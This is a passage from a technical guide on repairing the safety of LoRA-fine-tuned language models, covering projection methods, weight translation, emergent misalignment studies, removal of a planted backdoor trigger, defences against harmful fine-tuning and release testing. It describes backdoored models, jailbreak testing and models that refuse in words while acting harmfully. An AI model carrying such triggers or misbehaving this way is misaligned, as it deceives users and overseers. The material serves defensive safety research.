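where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training and safety training should overlap most, because they change the same behaviour in opposite ways. Instead, the greatest overlap was between maths and harmful training, or between maths and safety training when they used the second difference matrix. Repeating the weight tests one layer at a time didn't reveal any layer that separated safety from ordinary learning.

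This is strong evidence against the idea that a projection can remove harm without affecting skill. Ponkshe and colleagues' evidence from activations is weaker. They found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces, but two groups can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart. For example, if harmful prompts give values near +1 along some direction and harmless ones give values near −1, both groups lie on the same line, but a threshold at zero separates them. Chua and colleagues' harm direction could therefore exist despite the overlap.

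### Learning a correction for each adapter

Arazzi and colleagues also object to fixed directions, but because the correction an adapter needs varies by subject. For each subject, they trained one adapter on professional data alone and another on the same data with safety examples added. The difference between the two adapters' weights is the correction that would have made the first one safe. These corrections barely aligned across subjects, with a cosine of 0.028. Two random 4096 by 4096 matrices would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, so the corrections do share something. But a correction from one subject would account for only 0.028², or 0.08%, of the squared size of another.

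Their alternative, neural weight translation, trains small networks to predict the correction from the adapter itself. Each network takes one LoRA matrix as a list of numbers, compresses it and outputs a change to that matrix. Training reduces the distance between the corrected matrix and the matching matrix in the safe adapter. Each network's last layer starts at zero, so at first the network leaves the matrix unchanged. Matrices of the same shape share one network, whichever layer they come from.

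Two of their designs failed in opposite ways. A cautious translator preserved the professional knowledge but left many harmful answers. A stronger one moved every adapter towards the same generic safe state and lost much of the knowledge. They therefore blend the two:

W_new = (1 − g)T_cautious(W) + gT_strong(W)

A third network predicts g for each matrix from the position of its layer and from simple statistics, such as the mean and variance of the matrix's weights. g averaged between 0.18 and 0.30, so the blend comes mostly from the cautious translator.

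On Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Adapter | Harmful rate | Change in accuracy on professional questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 66.9% | – |
| Cautious translator | 18.7% | −3.9 points |
| Strong translator | 24.1% | −34.4 points |
| Blend | 7.2% | −8.8 points |
| Trained with safety data from the start | 0.1% | −6.9 points |

Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the blend cut the average harmful rate from about 70% to 13%. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public website. When Arazzi and colleagues left a subject out of the translator's training, the harmful rate on that subject rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points, so some of what the translator had learned applied to subjects it had not seen.

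Using the translator takes a single pass over the weights and no data. Building one takes a lot of work, though, because every base model needs its own translator and a collection of paired adapters. The study used adapters trained on ten datasets in each of eight subjects.

Their starting models were also pretrained models with no chat training, so they had no refusals to lose, and the translator was adding safety they had never had. Removing damage from an adapter on a chat model is a different problem, and the results may not carry over.

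### What would reconcile these results

The low cosine between corrections doesn't by itself rule out projection, because the same projection matrix changes each adapter differently. If the projection matrix is C = [1 0; 0 0], the update [1 0; 2 0] loses the 2 in its lower left, and the update [1 0; 0 2] loses the 2 in its lower right, so the two corrections are perpendicular. The low cosine is a much stronger argument against methods such as RESTA, which add the same change to every model.

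Random starting values might also explain part of the low cosine similarity between the corrections, because two LoRA runs with different random A matrices can learn the same behaviour through almost perpendicular updates. Training the same pair of adapters twice, with different starting values, would test this. If the two corrections for one subject also had a cosine near 0.03, the difference in subject would explain little of the low similarity.

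Different weight changes could still have the same effect on activations. Suppose the correction for medicine is [1 0; 0 0] and the correction for law is [0 1; 0 0]. These matrices are perpendicular, but if medical requests produce the input (1, 0) and legal requests produce (0, 1), both corrections add (1, 0) to the output. One small patch that adds this shared output whenever a request is harmful might then repair adapters from many subjects. Measuring how each correction changes the activations on the same harmful prompts would show whether they share an effect.

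Projection methods may also succeed for a reason unrelated to safety directions. Refusals might return suddenly once an adapter is weak enough, while task skill declines gradually. Any method that shrinks the adapter by about the right amount would then look good. One control would multiply the whole adapter by a constant between 0 and 1 and compare it with Safe LoRA and CSULoRA at the same task score. A second would replace V with random directions and shrink the update by the same amount. If the real V did no better than these controls, the success of both methods would be compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings.

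### Which correction to try first

An owner who has the training data should usually add safety examples and retrain, since this was the safest option in Arazzi and colleagues' tests, with little loss of skill. Ten safety examples were enough for a training set of about a thousand, but a larger set will need more.

Without the data, the easiest option is to reduce the adapter's scaling constant α in steps and measure safety and task skill at each one. If the base and chat weights are both available, CSULoRA is a sensible next step because it needs no threshold or training. If CSULoRA removes too much of the skill or leaves too many harmful answers, SafeMERGE is an alternative that requires one short training run and adds refusals as well as removing damage. An owner who can train could also use SafeReAct after merging the task adapter into the model.

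## Testing, merging and maintaining a repair

A repair is ready for release only when the model passes tests on prompts not used in training. Those tests should use the exact build that users will get, because merging and quantising can change the model after training.

### What to test

The order below runs roughly from the quickest test to the most laborious, so that an engineer can reject a bad repair early.

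1. Plain harmful requests from a different source than the training data. An adapter can learn the wording or topics of one dataset, so it also helps to leave a few whole topics out of training and test on those.
2. Disguised requests, such as role play, fiction and code. Some of the attack types should be absent from training. At least one attack should be adaptive, meaning that a program keeps rewriting the prompt until the repaired model gives in.
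3. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to measure over-refusal.
4. Ordinary capability, including whatever people mainly use the model for. Refusals and wrongly formatted answers need separate counts from wrong answers.
5. Long conversations, in which the harmful request comes after many harmless turns or builds up gradually. An adapter trained on single questions has had no practice at refusing late in a conversation.
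6. Tool use, if the model can run code, send messages or change files. The test should record the model's actions as well as its text, because a model can write a refusal and still take the harmful action.

Published tests of repairs to selected layers cover only part of this list. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test for jailbreaks or over-refusal, Zhao and colleagues did not test LED for over-refusal, and the SafeReAct experiments did not include jailbreaks. None of these tests involves tools or a long conversation; even MT-Bench conversations have only two turns.

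### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a repaired model gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts. If its true harmful rate on prompts of this kind is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

If a model gives no harmful answers to n test prompts, the upper limit on its true rate of harmful answers is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. A perfect score on 100 prompts is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3%. It takes 299 prompts without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

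Comparisons between two models are just as uncertain. Suppose the original model gives five harmful answers to 100 prompts and the repaired one gives none. If the two models were equally safe, the chance of all five failures coming from the original would be 0.030, and the chance of all five coming from the same model, whichever it was, would be 0.059. The second figure is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, and it just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With six failures against none, p would be 0.029.

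A paired test can be more sensitive when both models answer the same prompts, because it uses only the prompts on which their results differ. Suppose a repair reduces the number of harmful answers from 40 to 28 out of 200, fixing 16 prompts and breaking four. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.14, while McNemar's exact paired test gives 0.012.

Choosing the best of several adapters by test score can make the chosen one look safer than it is. The comparison of layer placements suggested earlier needs 16 training runs. If all 16 adapters had a true harmful rate of 3%, each would have a 4.8% chance of a perfect score on 100 prompts, and there would be a 54% chance that at least one got a perfect score. An engineer should therefore use one set of prompts to choose the adapter and another for the release test.

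### Repeated answers and judge errors

Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a refusal once may not produce one again. If a prompt has a 3% chance of a harmful answer each time, a user who tries it 25 times has a 53% chance of getting at least one. Test results should include both the share of harmful answers and the share of prompts that produced at least one.

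Repeated answers give less information than new prompts. With m answers to each of n prompts, the number of independent answers they are worth is

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Two studies of emergent misalignment made very different choices here. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, collected 50 answers to each of eight questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, collected four answers to each of 240. If ρ were 0.2, the 400 answers in the first study would be worth only 37 independent ones, while the 960 in the second would be worth 600.

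The judge's mistakes matter most when the true harmful rate is low. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A model with a true harmful rate of 2% would then get a measured rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, and most of the flagged answers would be safe. If s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags, the correction is

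true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Askin and colleagues compared the labels from their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a person's labels on 400 answers. The two agreed on 88% to 96% of the answers, depending on the type of request. That agreement is high enough to detect a large change, but it doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. Before a release, someone should read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others.

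### Emergent misalignment and a repair that looked too quick

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on careful answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. They did this with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters on all the modules they targeted. During training, they asked the model eight harmless questions and counted the answers that a judge rated both misaligned and coherent.

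In the first results, about 40 examples of careful advice removed most of the misbehaviour, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the careful answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the near-instant repair largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again. It isn't clear why length had this effect. The model may have mainly learned to write long answers, while its risky habits were associated with short ones.

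A standard safety test would have missed the original damage. Rao and colleagues also ran the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and found no strong sign of misalignment, because the models' answers to harmful questions had hardly changed. A repair for this kind of failure therefore needs to be tested with ordinary open questions.

Examining the adapter's weights was no substitute for testing the model's behaviour. An earlier study had found that the path of the weights during training turned sharply at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later phases.

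Askin and colleagues provide better evidence that LoRA can reverse emergent misalignment. They damaged three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on bad answers from one of 12 categories at a time. The categories combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four types of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries). To repair a model, they merged the damaging adapter into its weights and trained a new rank-32 adapter on all seven modules, using 4,100 good answers from one category.

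In most cases, the share of misaligned answers on a broad set of questions fell to nearly zero. The repair data didn't need to match the subject or the type of request that had caused the damage. An owner who still has the damaging adapter as a separate file could remove it instead, so this method is most useful when only the merged weights remain.

The near-zero rates don't prove that the models were fully repaired. Askin and colleagues don't describe matching the lengths of good and bad answers. They also leave refusals out of the calculation, so a model that had begun to refuse harmless questions would not have scored worse. The adapters weren't limited to selected layers, so the results don't show which layers to adapt.

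A good test set includes several types of request and plenty of open-ended questions. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between types of request, so a test made up only of advice questions could underestimate the damage in a model trained on bad summaries. Questions that left more room for a plausible harmful answer also produced more harmful answers.

The model that writes the repair data can also pass on misalignment. In another experiment, Askin and colleagues had misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B answer harmless prompts, and kept only the answers that a judge rated as reasonably safe and coherent. They then fine-tuned the original Llama on those answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 29.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the models that had written the data. In a related comparison, the original model's rate was 6.7%. An engineer should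 therefore test the model that writes the safe answers as well as filter the answers.

### Repairing a hidden trigger

Because a model with a hidden trigger can pass standard safety tests, no number of ordinary prompts can rule one out.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, start from a single reported failure, which consists of a prompt x and the harmful answer r that it produced. First they look for the words in the prompt that caused the answer. For each token i, with input vector e_i, they calculate

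S_i = ‖∂L/∂e_i‖, where L = −log P(r | x)

Each token's score is high if a small change to that token would strongly affect the probability of the harmful answer. A clustering algorithm splits the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and the high-scoring group is the suspected trigger.

Next they insert the suspected trigger into 150 other harmful prompts, varying its position but keeping its words in order. They train the model to refuse these prompts both with and without the trigger. Two penalties keep the model's predictions close to what they were before, one on 150 harmless prompts and one on the harmful prompts without the trigger.

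Patcher trains with LoRA at rank 32. It locates words in the prompt and doesn't try to locate the fault in the model, and the description of its set-up doesn't mention choosing layers. Patcher is therefore an example of adapter repair, but it provides no evidence for selecting layers.

Gao and colleagues tested five ways of planting a trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, which they had also trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The repair cut the harmful rate with the trigger present from between 95% and 99% to at most 1%, and accuracy on the reviews fell by at most three percentage points. When they left prompts with the trigger out of the refusal training, the harmful rate stayed between 88% and 96%. When they left out both penalties, the harmful rate fell to between 1% and 5%, but accuracy on the reviews dropped to 49%, no better than guessing.

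Patcher can't repair a model until someone reports a failure that contains the trigger. Most of the tests used the same short trigger, "Current year: 2026". A model with two independent triggers needed a second round of repair. The harmless training prompts apparently never contained the trigger, so the model might learn to refuse any request that mentions the year. After a repair like this, the over-refusal test should include harmless prompts with the trigger added.

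### Protecting a repair from later fine-tuning

Refusals can weaken again whenever someone fine-tunes the model, even on harmless data. *RefusalGuard* is an attempt to prevent this. At each layer it edits, it first finds the directions in the safe model's activations that are most closely linked to refusal. Then it trains small edits to the activations for the new task, with the model's weights frozen. If h is the original activation, h̃ the edited one and P the projection onto the refusal directions, the loss is

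L = L_task + λ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

The penalty discourages edits along the refusal directions and leaves the other directions free for the new task.

The stress test was to fine-tune Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on a very small set of harmful examples. On three sets of harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses rose to between 67% and 75% with ordinary LoRA but was no more than 3% with RefusalGuard.

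RefusalGuard does much less well on another measure in the same results, which appears to be the share of answers that got the maximum harmfulness score of 5. That share was between 21% and 35% with RefusalGuard, compared with 66% to 69% with LoRA, and RepBend did better than RefusalGuard on one of the three sets. It is hard to see how a model could refuse 97% of requests and still give the most harmful kind of answer to a third of them, although some answers may have opened with a refusal and then provided the information anyway. Whatever the explanation, the more favourable figures alone aren't a safe basis for a release.

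The protection also lowered accuracy compared with LoRA, by nine to ten points on school maths and about six points on two other tests. The models were ordinary released ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well RefusalGuard would protect a repair made with an adapter. RefusalGuard also works only if the person doing the fine-tuning agrees to use it. An owner who publishes the weights can't control that, but can still add refusals to the data for any later training and repeat the safety tests afterwards.

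### Separate adapters, merged adapters and rollback

If a configuration error leaves out an unmerged adapter, the unrepaired model still works normally on most requests, so nobody may notice. The server should not start without the adapter, and it should also check the model's behaviour.

Five harmful prompts are enough for a quick check that the adapter is present if the model responds to them very differently with and without it. Suppose each prompt has a 90% chance of getting a harmful answer without the adapter and a 1% chance with it. An alarm triggered by two or more harmful answers would miss an absent adapter about once in 2,000 checks and give a false alarm about once in 1,000.

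A merged repair can't drop out in this way, but it is harder to withdraw. Subtracting the update doesn't restore the original weights exactly, because merging rounded them, so the owner should keep the original model and the adapter as separate files and rebuild from those. Withdrawing a faulty repair also brings back the failure it corrected, so the rollback plan should name an earlier version that passed the safety tests or, if there is none, the features to switch off until a new repair is ready.

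To make a rebuild possible, the record for each version should include:

- checksums for the base model and the adapter, and the number format of each
- the adapter's rank, α, modules and layers, including whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1
- the training data and objective, the random seed, and the model that wrote the safe answers
- the test prompts, the judge and its instructions, and the sampling settings
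- the system prompt, the chat template and the version of the serving software

The model needs retesting after any change to its weights, its number format, or anything in the last item. Merging and quantising need particular care because merging into 4-bit weights can erase most of a repair.

### Prefix patches and the limits of stacking

An even smaller repair changes the input instead of the layers. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train 50 vectors and place them before the user's prompt, as if they were 50 extra tokens. For LLaMA-2-7B, that is 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 trainable numbers. They first train this prefix to make the model reproduce a safer model's answers, then apply DPO with the safer model's answers preferred to the original model's. The method needs only the safer model's text, so it works even if the engineer can't download that model.

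They compared the prefix with LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, using prompts that tend to draw out toxic text:

| Repair | Trainable parameters | Training time | Extra cost when running | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.0 million | 2.32 hours | 24.0% | 73% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
| Prefix patch | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 69% |

Merging the LoRA adapter would remove the extra computation it adds at run time, so the prefix is faster only if the adapter is kept separate. The prefix is small and easy to distribute, and it needs no merging, which is useful with a 4-bit model. Arif and colleagues trained prefixes for three 4-bit models that answered harmful requests, and the harmful rates fell to about the level of the safer models. But like a separate adapter, a prefix protects the model only when the server includes it. It also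 did badly against hidden triggers. In Gao and colleagues' tests on the sentiment task, it left the harmful rate at 90% or more for four of the five attacks.

Prefix patches interfered with each other when Arif and colleagues tried to correct two problems in one model. A patch for toxicity reduced the toxic rate from 100% to 43%. The table shows the toxic rate when they also trained the model against gender bias.

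| How they added the second repair | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| Averaged two separately trained prefixes | 100% |
| Trained a second prefix to run beside the first | 83% |
| Trained the same prefix further, with old examples mixed in | 58% |
| Trained the same prefix further, without old examples | 58% |

Arif and colleagues recommend mixing in old examples, which helped with gender bias and kept the text more fluent but did not change the toxic rate. They also conclude that placing prefixes one after another is a simple way to combine them, which is hard to reconcile with a toxic rate of 83%.

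Zhang and colleagues found that repeated LoRA repairs can also become less effective or reduce ordinary ability. Each new repair should therefore have to pass all the earlier tests as well as its own. Developers should stop stacking patches when a new one makes an earlier test clearly worse, or when the total loss of ability since the original model exceeds the agreed limit. They should then go back to the original weights and train one adapter on all the data collected so far. If that adapter can't pass every test, the model probably needs full safety retraining or replacement with a newer release. Arif and colleagues likewise present their patches as a stopgap between major releases.

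### Acceptance criteria for a release

The owner should set the limits before seeing any results. These would be reasonable for a general chat model, but a model for children or for medical advice would need stricter ones:

| Test | Size | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| New plain harmful requests | 1,000 prompts | No more than 4 harmful answers (true rate below 1%) |
| Disguised requests | 300 prompts | No more than 8 harmful answers (true rate below 5%) |
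| Harmless look-alikes | 500 prompts | Refusals rise by less than 3 points, even at the upper end of the 95% interval |
| Ordinary capability | At least 1,000 questions for each main skill | Accuracy falls by less than 3 points, even at the lower end of the interval |
| Long conversations | 100 conversations | No harmful answers (true rate below about 3%) |
| Tool use | 100 tasks | No harmful actions (true rate below about 3%) |

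Passing a test of 300 plain requests with no failures allowed would also show that the true failure rate is below 1%. But a good model with a true rate of 0.2% would fail that test 45% of the time, compared with about 5% for the 1,000-prompt version.

Two further conditions don't depend on test scores. Someone other than the person who trained the adapter should be able to rebuild the release from its records, and the team should have practised the rollback at least once. If a repair fails any row of the table, the next version needs to be tested on new prompts for that row, because the engineer will have used the old failures to improve the repair.
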